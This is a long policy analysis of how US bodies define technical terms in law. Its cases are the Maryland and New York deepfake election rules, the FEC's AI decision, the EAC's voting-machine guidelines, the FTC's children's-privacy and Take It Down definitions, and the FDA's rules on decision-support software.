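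The legislature's definition came in May 2026, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 444 (Senate Bill 141)* (2026). It covers an image or recording that someone intentionally creates or manipulates, with generative AI or other digital technology, to produce a realistic but false depiction of a person. The test is whether "an ordinary person would conclude" that the image or recording is real.

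| | New York statute (2024) | Maryland board's rule (2022) | Maryland statute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Image, video, audio, text | Audio or video recording | Image, audio or video recording |
| What the fake shows | Speech, conduct or an event | Any action, sound or image | A person |
| Satire | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Effect | Label | Label | Crime, if intent and harm are present |

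The two definitions can give different results for the same fake. In June 2026 a Republican candidate for governor, Ed Hale, posted an AI-generated photograph of a primary opponent embracing the Democratic governor, Wes Moore. The photograph depicts people, so it could meet the new statute's definition, but a still photograph is probably not an "audio or video recording" under the board's rule. The board's rule would cover a fake video of ballots burning in an empty polling station if a political committee used it, but the statute's definition would not, because no person appears in it.

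The board was able to write its early definition without engineers because the definition did not need to name any technique. "Computer software" covers whatever tool a campaign uses, so the rule did not become outdated when AI video improved. But the rule is also broad, with no exemption for satire and no requirement that anyone be deceived. An obviously absurd video with realistic effects might need the same disclaimer as a fabricated confession.

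### What applying the words requires

Whoever applies such a definition has to establish that the material is fake, judge the purpose of the person who spread it, and act while voters can still use the result. Only the first task is technical, and in campaign cases it is often the easiest, because the person depicted knows whether the material is real. Hochul, for example, knows whether she spoke the words in a video. Forensic skill matters more when that person has a reason to lie, as a candidate would about a genuine recording of a bribe.

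A 2024 Maryland bill would have required labels on "synthetic media" and let the state elections board ask a court to stop violations. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), the board and the State Prosecutor said their existing staff could not take on the work. The department estimated that two new posts, a forensic computer investigator for the prosecutor and an administrator for the board, would cost $208,665 in the first year.

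The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), which analysed the 2026 law as first introduced, estimated no direct effect on spending and noted that the board already monitored and corrected false election information. This does not contradict the earlier estimate, because the two bills gave the board different work. But the prosecutor faced the same problem in both years, and the 2026 note included no money for a forensic investigator.

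Intent and harm are harder to prove than fakery. A person breaks the 2026 law only if they act knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing how somebody votes, and the deepfake harms, or is intended to harm, a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm. After the bill was introduced, the legislature added the harm requirement and a clause that bars the State Administrator of Elections from seeking court orders against online services over other people's posts. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the board and a broadcasters' association in favour of the bill, and the Motion Picture Association in favour with amendments, but does not link any of them to these changes.

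In the autumn, a restaurant owned by a county candidate posted an image of a newspaper's front page that falsely described the candidate as the incumbent. The candidate said that an advertising agency had used AI to sharpen a photograph of the page, and the AI had invented the text. Maryland's two definitions probably don't cover the image, because a front page is neither a recording nor a depiction of a person speaking or acting.

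The board can act quickly only on a narrow range of falsehoods. When the State Administrator receives a credible report of false information about the time, place or manner of an election, its results or voting rights, the Administrator must publish a correction and may ask a court to order removal. A fabricated confession by a candidate fits none of these categories, so the board passes such complaints to the State Prosecutor, who has no duty to correct the record before election day.

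### Enforcement and the courts

By the day before the November 2026 election, Maryland's board had received five complaints under the new law and found one violation, according to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026). The violation was an advertisement that gave the wrong date for Election Day, an error anyone could identify without technical expertise. Moore's lawyers had also complained about an advertisement that used his likeness to suggest opposition to a ballot measure, and the board did not answer questions about that complaint's status. The prosecutor's office declined to describe how it reviews complaints.

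Five complaints could mean that campaigns made few deepfakes in Maryland or that people did not know where to report them. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements nationwide that were made or enhanced with AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten did not disclose the use of AI. The count includes harmless uses and does not show how many advertisements broke a law.

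In other states, candidates have led the response. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that by October candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) covers a dispute that month over an ad depicting a state senator.

Some of these laws have failed in court. In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, barred Montana from enforcing its 2025 deepfake law against Dan Bartel, a former state lawmaker, and his political action committee, which had been accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Watters concluded that the law probably violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The order protects only Bartel and the committee,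 so Montana could still try to enforce the law against others.

In the 60 days before an election, Montana's law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive a voter. Those words do not require the depiction to be false, and most attack advertisements are meant to injure a reputation. New York's and Maryland's definitions are narrower on this point because they require a false or altered depiction.

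A narrower definition may not be enough. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice challenged California's ban on deceptive election media. A federal judge blocked most of the ban in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The judge also rejected a companion law that would have required large platforms to remove such material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

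Statutory definitions usually have an advantage over agency definitions in court, but not against constitutional objections. Maryland's rule and Montana's statute are both subject to the First Amendment, and technical expertise in the drafting would not exempt either.

It is unclear how much the labels help, which matters to a court weighing their burden on speech. A Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study that tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. People who saw a label believed the posts' claims less, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it.

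### The Federal Election Commission declines

State laws may not reach federal races. Louisiana's labelling law, for example, excludes candidates for federal office. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, was the obvious body to deal with those races. Federal law forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to revise its rules on this "fraudulent misrepresentation" to state that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI advertisements.

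The commission received more than 2,000 comments and refused to write a rule in September 2024, fourteen months after the petition. Commissioners voted three to one against a rule, with two abstentions, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a note from an association of political consultants. They then voted five to one to publish the formal refusal, FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), together with an "interpretive rule", which is guidance despite its name.

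The FEC's stated reason for refusing to make a new rule was that none was necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, the FEC described the existing ban as "technology neutral" and covering every means of fraudulent misrepresentation, including AI. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) presents the interpretive rule as an explanation of how existing regulations apply. Two commissioners who supported it wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) that it supplied clarity at a critical time before the 2024 election.

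The interpretive rule settled an easy question, since few people would argue that a fraud becomes legal because the fraudster used AI. It left open the harder question of whether a fake video of an opponent is the kind of fraud the law describes. On one view, a campaign that fabricates an opponent's words is speaking as the opponent. On the other, a campaign that signs its advertisement "paid for by" its own committee is not posing as anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out that the rule does not specify whether a deepfake of a candidate's words counts, and leaves the commission to decide case by case.

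Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had criticized the compromise when the draft appeared. In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, he accused the commission of being prepared to "punt on a simple request" and maintained that its authority over fraudulent misrepresentation fits deepfakes exactly. The dispute was over legal interpretation, so a shortage of engineers does not explain the refusal, and an outside committee of AI experts could not have settled it.

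Deciding case by case also requires enough commissioners. At the end of April 2025 the FEC fell below the four members it needs to rule on a complaint, and it stayed below four for the rest of the year. Under a binding rule, campaigns would still have known what was allowed.

### How a voting-machine guideline is made

The FEC also wrote the first national standards for voting machines, in 1990. Congress moved that work to the new EAC in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after disputed punch-card ballots delayed the result of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. The act itself defines a "voting system", roughly as the equipment and software used to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep an audit trail. It leaves the EAC to decide what such a system must do to earn federal certification.

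The EAC is small. It had about $9 million to spend in 2019, and Congress required it to give more than $1 million of that to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In return it gets a Technical Guidelines Development Committee, chaired by NIST's director. The other 14 members include election officials, specialists in access for disabled people, representatives of two engineering and standards bodies, and scientists who know voting technology.

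A new version of the guidelines goes through these steps:

1. The committee drafts recommendations, with research and much of the writing by NIST staff.
2. The EAC's executive director turns them into a proposal and sends it to two boards. One consists of 110 state and local election officials, and the other of advisers from government bodies and interest groups.
3. The EAC publishes the proposal, invites public comment and holds a hearing. It cannot vote until the boards have had 90 days to review the text.
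4. At least three of the four commissioners vote to adopt it.
5. Manufacturers submit machines to private laboratories that NIST has evaluated and the EAC has accredited. If a machine passes, the EAC certifies it.

EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) states that following the guidelines is voluntary except in states whose own laws require it. The EAC's main sanction is to withdraw a machine's certification. The manufacturer may then no longer advertise the machine as certified, and, according to EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the commission immediately notifies election officials and the public.

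| Version | Adopted by | Date | Years since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national standards | FEC | 1990 | |
| Revised standards | FEC | 2002 | 12 |
| Guidelines 1.0 | EAC | December 2005 | 4 |
| Guidelines 1.1 | EAC | March 2015 | 9 |
| Guidelines 2.0 | EAC | February 2021 | 6 |

Certified machines arrive later still. The certification programme came into full effect in January 2007, according to EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009) reported that the first machine to pass version 1.0, from MicroVote General, was certified in February 2009 after a 17-month evaluation. The wait was longer for version 2.0. The manufacturer Hart InterCivic says its Verity Vanguard system was certified on 7 July 2025, nearly four and a half years after the EAC adopted that version. The EAC (2025)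 called the certification a major milestone and promised that more systems would follow.

### Two periods without a quorum

The act requires three commissioners to approve any formal action, and the EAC has twice had fewer. The first shortage began in December 2010. A year later the EAC had no commissioners, and it had none until the Senate confirmed three in December 2014. The EAC had published a draft of version 1.1 for comment in 2009, but staff could not complete it without commissioners to vote. The new commissioners took office in January 2015 and adopted version 1.1 at the end of March.

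That quick adoption shows that by the end a lack of votes, not unfinished technical work, was holding the draft back. The second period without a quorum explains less of the next delay. In February 2018 the EAC (2018) expected to release version 2.0 later that year, and its two boards were already reviewing the text. A commissioner left in March, and the EAC had no quorum until February 2019. That accounts for about eleven months, but version 2.0 appeared more than two years later than expected. Much of the remaining time was spent writing detailed test requirements for the broad principles and taking comments on them.

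The specialists' involvement improved the committee's recommendations. In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer on the development committee, and John Wack of NIST proposed that voting systems be "software-independent", meaning that an undetected software error could never cause an undetectable change in the result. A paper ballot that the voter can check and officials can recount meets this requirement, while a purely electronic touchscreen does not. The committee included the requirement in its 2007 recommendations. The requirement did not need a new test method for each kind of software bug, and it could still apply as technology changed.

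The EAC required it only in version 2.0, fourteen years later. No machine passed that version until 2025, and by then states had bought a generation of equipment without a federal standard requiring it. Many had moved to paper anyway, under their own laws or because of pressure from computer scientists. They were free to do this because the guidelines were voluntary, which limited the harm from the delay.

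### The 2025 executive order

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14248, which instructed the EAC to change the guidelines so that voting systems would give voters a paper record they could check and would not count votes from a barcode or QR code, except where needed for disabled voters. Some machines print a voter's choices both in words and in a code, and the scanner reads the code. The order gave the EAC 180 days to review and, where appropriate, recertify machines under the new standards, and to rescind all certifications based on earlier ones.

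The objection to barcodes is reasonable on technical grounds, because a voter who checks the words cannot tell whether the code matches them. Officials can reply that recounts or audits of the printed words would reveal a mismatch. Weighing those arguments is the development committee's job, but the order decided the question before the committee had considered it. The timetable was also impractical. The boards' review alone could take half of the 180 days, and the first machine to meet version 2.0 took years to appear.

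The deadline expired in September 2025. On 23 December the EAC's migration page still described version 2.0 as the newest standard and offered to help election officials explain the "continued security and certification" of machines approved under versions 1.0 and 1.1. So the EAC had not carried out the mass withdrawal of certifications by then. Federal judges had blocked other parts of the order, including one on proof of citizenship.

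Congress designed the EAC to resist this sort of instruction by giving it members from both parties and requiring three votes to act. The same requirement stopped its work for four years after 2010. The expertise it borrows from NIST is less protected, because the NIST director, who chairs the committee, is a presidential appointee inside the Commerce Department. A president could influence the chair without interfering with the commission.

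Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their voting machines, so the laboratories have a commercial reason to keep them satisfied. NIST evaluates the laboratories and the EAC decides whether to accredit them, but these checks depend on people who can tell a thorough test report from a superficial one, and an agency with a small technical staff has few of them.

### What expertise a board could borrow

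State boards could copy part of this arrangement for deepfakes. Maryland's estimate of one investigator suggests there would be too little forensic work to justify a laboratory in every state, but several states could share one, or NIST could evaluate private laboratories as it does for voting machines. The laboratories would help with disputed recordings, but they would not decide whether a cartoon is satire or whether a campaign meant to mislead, and most of the New York and Maryland complaints depend on such questions.

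Speed is a bigger obstacle. A voting machine stays in use for a decade or more, so a late guideline still improves the next purchase, but a late finding about a campaign video does little for the voters who saw it. Candace Turitto, who directs a political analytics programme at the University of Maryland, told the Baltimore Sun that a campaign might consider a $5,000 fine an acceptable price, especially if legal action came after the election.

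The EAC's recent work on electronic poll books is a more useful model than its guidelines. Poll books, the tablets poll workers use to check voters in, fall outside the guidelines, so the EAC (2025) created a separate programme to set requirements for them and for other election technology. It announced the first certified poll book in February 2025. A state board could likewise publish a short list of examples of labelled and unlabelled campaign material before each election season, and revise it as new techniques appear. Maryland's board has already written a broader rule in seven months.

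## The FTC and the definition of children's personal information

Unlike Maryland's election board, which had no express power to define a deepfake, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, has had express power to extend a technical definition since 1998. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children, and others that know they are dealing with a child, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The law fixes the definition of a child as someone under 13, which Congress has never changed, but it defines personal information with a list that the FTC can add to.

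According to the text on govinfo, the government's archive of legal texts, the statute defines personal information as "individually identifiable information about an individual collected online", including names, home addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers. The definition also includes "any other identifier" that the FTC determines "permits the physical or online contacting of a specific individual". Other facts, such as a child's hobbies, become personal information once a company combines them with one of these identifiers.

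The FTC can therefore add an identifier only if it lets someone contact a particular person, and every revision of the rule has led to an argument about what that means.

| Version | Work began | In force | Time taken | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | October 1998 | April 2000 | 1½ years | Photographs combined with contact information |
| First amendments | April 2010 | July 2013 | 3¼ years | Device identifiers, precise location, photographs and recordings on their own |
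| Second amendments | July 2019 | June 2025 | Almost 6 years | Biometric identifiers |

The FTC also reviewed the rule in the mid-2000s and kept it unchanged, in a notice titled *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2006). The definition went 13 years before its first update, then another 12 without one.

### What the first rule left out

Congress gave the FTC one year to write the original rule. The agency published a proposal in April 1999, received 132 comments and published the final text that November, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999). The only comment on the age limit came from the American Psychological Association, which supported the limit.

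The most consequential decision concerned numbers that identify a computer. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that websites automatically collect some of these, such as a static IP address (a fixed internet address) or a processor's serial number. If they counted as personal information, nearly every children's site would have to comply with the rule. The FTC decided that they counted only if a company linked them to something like a name. It similarly told a group of networks that placed advertisements on many sites, including DoubleClick, that the rule did not cover a network that neither collected nor held personal information.

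Together, the two answers allowed an advertising network to follow a child's browser from site to site without asking a parent, as long as it never attached a name or other contact details. Small website owners also benefited, because a site that collected nothing else didn't have to identify its visitors' parents.

### Cookies, location and photographs

By the next revision, children were using social networks and smartphones, and apps could determine a phone's location. Silverman (2013), in *FTC Announces COPPA Rule Changes*, names these as the main developments behind the amendments. The FTC opened its review in April 2010, published proposals in September 2011 and August 2012, and issued the final text in January 2013.

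The FTC proposed to cover "persistent identifiers", such as a number in a cookie (a small file that a website stores in the browser) or a phone's device number. Most commenters on the second proposal opposed it. Companies including Facebook and Microsoft argued that the FTC was exceeding its power because such a number permits contact with a device, not a specific individual. The FTC replied in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013) that a specific person is using the device at any given moment. It added that families also share telephone numbers and home addresses, both of which Congress had included in its list of personal information.

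That reply deals well with shared devices but less completely with the word "contacting". A network that recognises a phone can show it an advertisement but cannot necessarily call or write to its owner. The FTC treated choosing an advertisement to suit one user as a way of contacting that user.

Industry lost the main argument but won changes to the wording. The 2012 proposal covered an identifier that can recognise a user over time *or* across different sites, and the final rule says over time *and* across different sites. The final definition therefore excludes a cookie that only one game can read and that only saves a child's score there. It still includes a device number that many apps can read, although a company needs no consent if it collects only that number and uses it solely for "support for internal operations". This exception covers tasks such as security, remembering a player's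 settings, and choosing advertisements to match the page, but not advertising based on a child's past browsing. The Institute for Public Representation, writing for children's advocates, feared that the exception was broad enough to allow much of the tracking behind targeted marketing.

Companies also complained that the list of permitted tasks would go out of date. One trade association called it "immobile short of another rulemaking". The FTC responded by creating a procedure for adding tasks, which requires it to publish each request for comment and decide within 120 days. It has no similarly fast procedure for adding an identifier to the definition of personal information. The FTC can therefore loosen the rule in four months, but the changes that tightened it took more than three years to complete in 2013 and nearly six in 2025.

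Industry had less success on location data. The statute lists a physical address, "including street name and name of a city or town", and the FTC decided that location data precise enough to identify a street and town already met that description. The Interactive Advertising Bureau objected that a street can be long, citing Sepulveda Boulevard in the Los Angeles area, which runs for more than 40 miles. The FTC answered that Congress had not required a house number.

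The original rule covered a photograph only when a company combined it with information that allowed contact with the child. In 2013 the FTC extended the rule to any photograph, video or recording containing a child's image or voice. Some commenters called this premature because facial recognition was at an early stage. The FTC adopted its proposal without qualification, citing the technology's rapid progress and the location data that photographs often carry. It was right about the technology, which people now use to unlock their phones.

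The current definition, in the eCFR, names IP addresses and processor serial numbers as examples of persistent identifiers. The FTC had left both out in 1999. The statute had not changed, so an express delegation let the agency reverse its decision without a new law, although it took 13 years to do so.

### Fingerprints, usernames and avatars

The second review began in July 2019, when the FTC asked for comment on school software, voice-controlled devices and platforms that host other people's videos for children. It received more than 175,000 comments. The FTC published its proposal four and a half years later, in January 2024, and the final text 15 months after that. It did not finalize the rules on school software because the Department of Education was planning to change its own privacy regulations. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the other amendments.

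The main addition was biometric identifiers, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that a computer can use to recognise someone. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the proposal listed fingerprints, eye patterns, DNA and "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Companies objected that the last phrase was too broad. A virtual-reality game might derive a head movement from facial data without being able to tell one player from another. The FTC agreed that the phrase might cover data that cannot identify anyone and replaced it with narrower examples, such as voiceprints, gait patterns and facial templates.

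The FTC refused a second request, to cover biometric data only when a company "is" using it for recognition, and kept the words "can be used". The narrower wording would have let a company store children's faceprints for a later purpose, and the FTC would have had to prove actual use. The FTC also rejected an exception for data that a company promptly deletes, but kept a limited exception for audio files of a child's voice.

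State attorneys general asked the FTC to include in the biometric category images and recordings from which software could extract a template, but the FTC declined. This probably matters little for faces and voices, because the 2013 amendments already cover a child's photographs and recordings.

A company could still argue that some biometric identifiers fail the statute's contact test. A fingerprint can open an account, and so is tied to a reachable person. The link is weaker for DNA, which the FTC described as permitting contact "in some circumstances", particularly when combined with other data. Even with an express delegation, a court would check whether an identifier fits the words "permits" and "contacting".

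The FTC had also asked whether to cover a username that strangers could use to find the same child on another service, and an avatar (a cartoon or figure that represents a player) generated from a child's photograph. Most commenters opposed both ideas. The FTC left both out because it found too little evidence of how often children reuse usernames, or that avatars identify anyone. It also accepted the objection that companies unable to tell which usernames children had reused would treat all of them as personal information, and would then have to collect parents' details to ask for consent.

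The FTC could have required companies to provide that evidence instead of relying on volunteers. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to report on their practices, and it could have used such an order to find out how many children use the same name on several services. Industry opponents of the biometric category also offered little evidence, warning of harm to innovation without giving cost figures, and the FTC cited this as one reason for discounting the warning.

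Some requests went beyond the authority Congress had delegated to the FTC. A consumer group wanted the rule to cover inferences, such as a company's guess about a child's health or interests. The FTC answered that COPPA regulates information collected *from* a child, so only Congress could extend coverage to inferences drawn from other sources. According to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025), the FTC's commentary on the rule includes a requirement for consent before a company uses children's data to train AI.

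Neither side dominated these revisions. In 2013 companies failed to keep device identifiers out of the definition but obtained a wide exception for their own operations, and in 2025 they narrowed the biometric category but failed to block it. The process is unusually easy to follow because the FTC addressed objections one at a time in its notices and named who made them in footnotes, whereas New York City's consumer department explained each of its changes in a phrase or so.

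Congress may eventually write some of the FTC's definition into the statute. *UNOFFICIAL COPPA 2.0 Statutory Text*, the law firm HWG's version of the law as a pending bill would amend it, adds geolocation to the list of personal information and keeps the FTC's power to add other identifiers. The FTC added geolocation by rule in 2013, and if the bill passes, a later commission could no longer remove it.

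### Lawyers and technologists

The FTC had hardly any technologists on staff when it wrote the original rule. It appointed its first chief technologist, the computer scientist Edward Felten, in late 2010, a few months after the first review began. According to an FTC post, technical staff later worked in several parts of the agency, including the privacy division, a research office and a unit that investigates technology companies.

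In February 2023 the commissioners voted 4–0 to create a separate Office of Technology, according to Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office*. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that about 12 hires would roughly double the number of technologists. That implies a total of about two dozen in an agency with several hundred lawyers, so lawyers would still have outnumbered technologists by more than ten to one.

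The 2013 and 2025 notices for the children's rule name seven staff members as contacts, all of them attorneys. Technologists may have advised them, but the FTC had few, and they also had to help with investigations across the whole economy. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* puts the privacy and identity-protection staff at 63 people in 2021, not all of whom worked on children's data. Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Digiday that the agency struggled to match the pay and careers that technology companies offer. Being the only technologist in a division, and the person everyone comes to for everything, also put people off.

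Since 2025 the FTC has had fewer people and less independence. Techdirt's *Trump Illegally Purges FTC’s Democratic Commissioners, Gutting What’s Left Of Agency Independence* (2025) reported that President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March of that year. In May the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress of a plan to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. The Office of Technology survived, and its FTC page listed an acting chief in December 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire FTC commissioners, according to Techdirt. Congress has continued to propose new work for the agency. *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026) describes a plan for a task force against digital scams and a senior Democrat's doubts that a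 weakened FTC could manage it.

Staffing does not explain how long the FTC took to write and revise the rule, since it was fastest in 1999, when it had the fewest technologists, and slowest from 2019 to 2025, when it had the most. The most obvious difference is that Congress set a deadline for the original rule but not for the amendments. The comparison cannot isolate the deadline's effect, however, because the later reviews also dealt with more complicated technology, and the last one with a large number of comments and three changes of chair. More technologists might have helped with the questions about usernames and avatars, which the FTC set aside for lack of evidence.

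### Click-to-cancel and the slower procedure

COPPA also directed the FTC to write the children's rule through ordinary notice and comment, which spared the agency a procedure that slows many of its other rules. The statute treats the rule as if the FTC had issued it under section 18 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers rules against unfair or deceptive practices, so companies that break it face the same enforcement as they would for breaking a section 18 rule.

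A real section 18 rule takes longer. Congress added most of the extra steps in 1975 and 1980, after businesses complained that the FTC was regulating too aggressively:

1. The FTC publishes an advance notice describing the problem and possible remedies, and sends it to committees in Congress.
2. It publishes a proposal, for which it needs reason to believe that the practice is widespread. If it expects the rule to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, it must also publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
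3. Anyone interested may ask for an informal hearing before a presiding officer, and may cross-examine witnesses on important factual disputes.
4. The FTC publishes the final rule with its findings and, for a large rule, a final analysis.

The click-to-cancel rule, which would have required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start, failed at the second step. The FTC began work in 2019, published its proposal in 2023 and finished in October 2024. It published no preliminary analysis because it had estimated that the annual effect would be under $100 million. The presiding officer at the hearing disagreed with that estimate. The FTC counted about 106,000 companies that offered such subscriptions, so the total would pass $100 million if each spent about $950. The officer calculated that the cost would stay below the limit only if each company needed fewer than 23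 hours of professional help at the lowest rate.

The FTC accepted the higher figure and published a final analysis with the finished rule, but it never published the preliminary one. In July 2025, days before the main provisions were due to take effect, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the entire rule. The judges did not decide whether the rule was a good idea, but held that the omission had deprived companies of the chance to challenge the FTC's analysis before the agency decided.

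The FTC made a poor estimate and then chose not to repeat a step when somebody pointed out the mistake. Repeating the step would have taken months, perhaps more, but the FTC lost more than five years of work instead. An engineer could not have prevented this, and the FTC has a bureau of economists. Technical capacity includes knowing which analysis the law requires and when, which an agency full of lawyers ought to know.

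The slow procedure sometimes moves quickly. The FTC's rule against impersonating a government body or business took effect in April 2024, two years and three months after the advance notice. Both revisions of the children's rule took longer. The impersonation rule met little opposition, since few people defend the practice. In September 2026 the agency asked whether to extend that rule, or take other action, against advertising practices that help scams spread, according to Newsroom America.

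### The Take It Down Act

In the Take It Down Act of May 2025, Congress wrote the definition itself. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It also covers a "digital forgery", defined as an intimate image of an identifiable person that was made or altered with software, AI or other technological means, and that a reasonable person viewing the whole image would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The FTC enforces the removal duty, but the Act gives it no power to amend the definition or write rules.

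Like the Maryland board's rule, this definition does not depend on a particular technique, so it should stay useful longer than a list of identifiers. As image generators improve, more fakes will meet the test of realism. The definition leaves out images that are plainly artificial but still humiliating. Victims of those images would have to rely on other laws or platforms' own policies until Congress changed the wording.

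The Take It Down Act required platforms to have a removal process for intimate images in place by 19 May 2026. By the next day the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to report a platform that misses the deadline. An FTC text reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) tells victims that the duty to remove images also covers deepfakes and copies of an image. The agency also planned a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). No fine or lawsuit by the FTC under the Act has come to light.

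The Justice Department, which handles criminal enforcement, has been more active. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a flurry of prosecutions by July and cited another report that raised concerns about some of the cases.

Congress wrote the definition into the statute, but the FTC still faces some technical questions. A platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "identical copies" of an image that it knows about. Software that looks for exact file matches will miss a cropped or compressed copy, while software that looks for similar pictures will find it but may also remove harmless ones. The Act does not specify whether a cropped picture counts as identical. The FTC can state its view in guidance or try to settle the matter through the section 18 procedure, under which its click-to-cancel rule failed.

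## The FDA and the line between medical software and medical devices

Technical expertise does not guarantee stable definitions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, employs far more scientists and engineers than the FTC or any state election board. Yet since 2017 it has published four different interpretations of one short passage in a statute, and the status of some software as a medical device has changed twice.

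The passage determines whether certain programs are medical devices. Federal law defines a device mainly by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease, so software alone can be a device. The maker of a device may need the FDA's permission before selling it. For a moderate-risk product, the maker usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. The riskiest products generally need clinical evidence of their own. A company can sell a program that is not a device without meeting these requirements.

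### What Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took five kinds of software out of the device definition. Four are fairly easy to recognise: programs for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying test data. The fifth is some "clinical decision support", which helps a doctor or nurse decide what to do for a patient. It is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists:

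1. **Images and signals:** the maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. **Medical information:** the software displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
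4. **Independent review:** it lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

Congress also let the government bring exempt software back under regulation by notifying the public, taking comments and issuing a final order finding that the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Other clauses keep some software regulated without such an order, including software that meets the test for the riskiest class of device. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) warned soon after the Act passed that many decision-support programs could still face regulation. The FDA has set the boundary through guidance on what the four criteria mean, and does not appear to have issued an order against decision-support software.

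### One sepsis alarm, four answers

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Suppose a program checks each patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and routine temperature and pulse readings, and alerts a nurse when sepsis looks likely. In 2016 it was unclear whether such a program counted as a medical device. The FDA had announced in 2011 that it planned guidance on decision-support software, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Guidance on Decision Support Software*, but by 2016 had not published a draft.

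The first draft, the FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), made exemption from device regulation depend mainly on whether a program explained its recommendations. The program had to state its purpose, inputs and reasoning, and a clinician had to be able to reach the same recommendation without it, using public sources. A sepsis alarm that applied and displayed a published checklist would probably have been exempt, but one that used an undisclosed formula would have been a device. Few machine-learning models could have passed, since a nurse cannot rework their calculations by hand.

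Several commenters objected to the FDA's interpretation of the exemption (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software*). In September 2019 the agency published a second draft, which no longer required public sources. Machine learning software could now qualify for the exemption if users had enough information to confirm the basis for a recommendation (Lenz 2019, *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*).

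The second draft also borrowed a risk framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The framework separates software that "informs" care from software that "drives" care, treats or diagnoses. The FDA decided that only informing counted as a recommendation. Driving care included identifying early signs of a disease, as a sepsis alarm does, so the alarm was probably a device even if it clearly explained the basis for its warnings.

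The FDA's 2019 draft was hard to apply consistently. It placed software that helps "predict risk of a disease" in the driving category. But in one of its examples, a machine-learning program that identifies diabetic patients at higher risk of heart problems after surgery would be exempt if it explained its logic and inputs.

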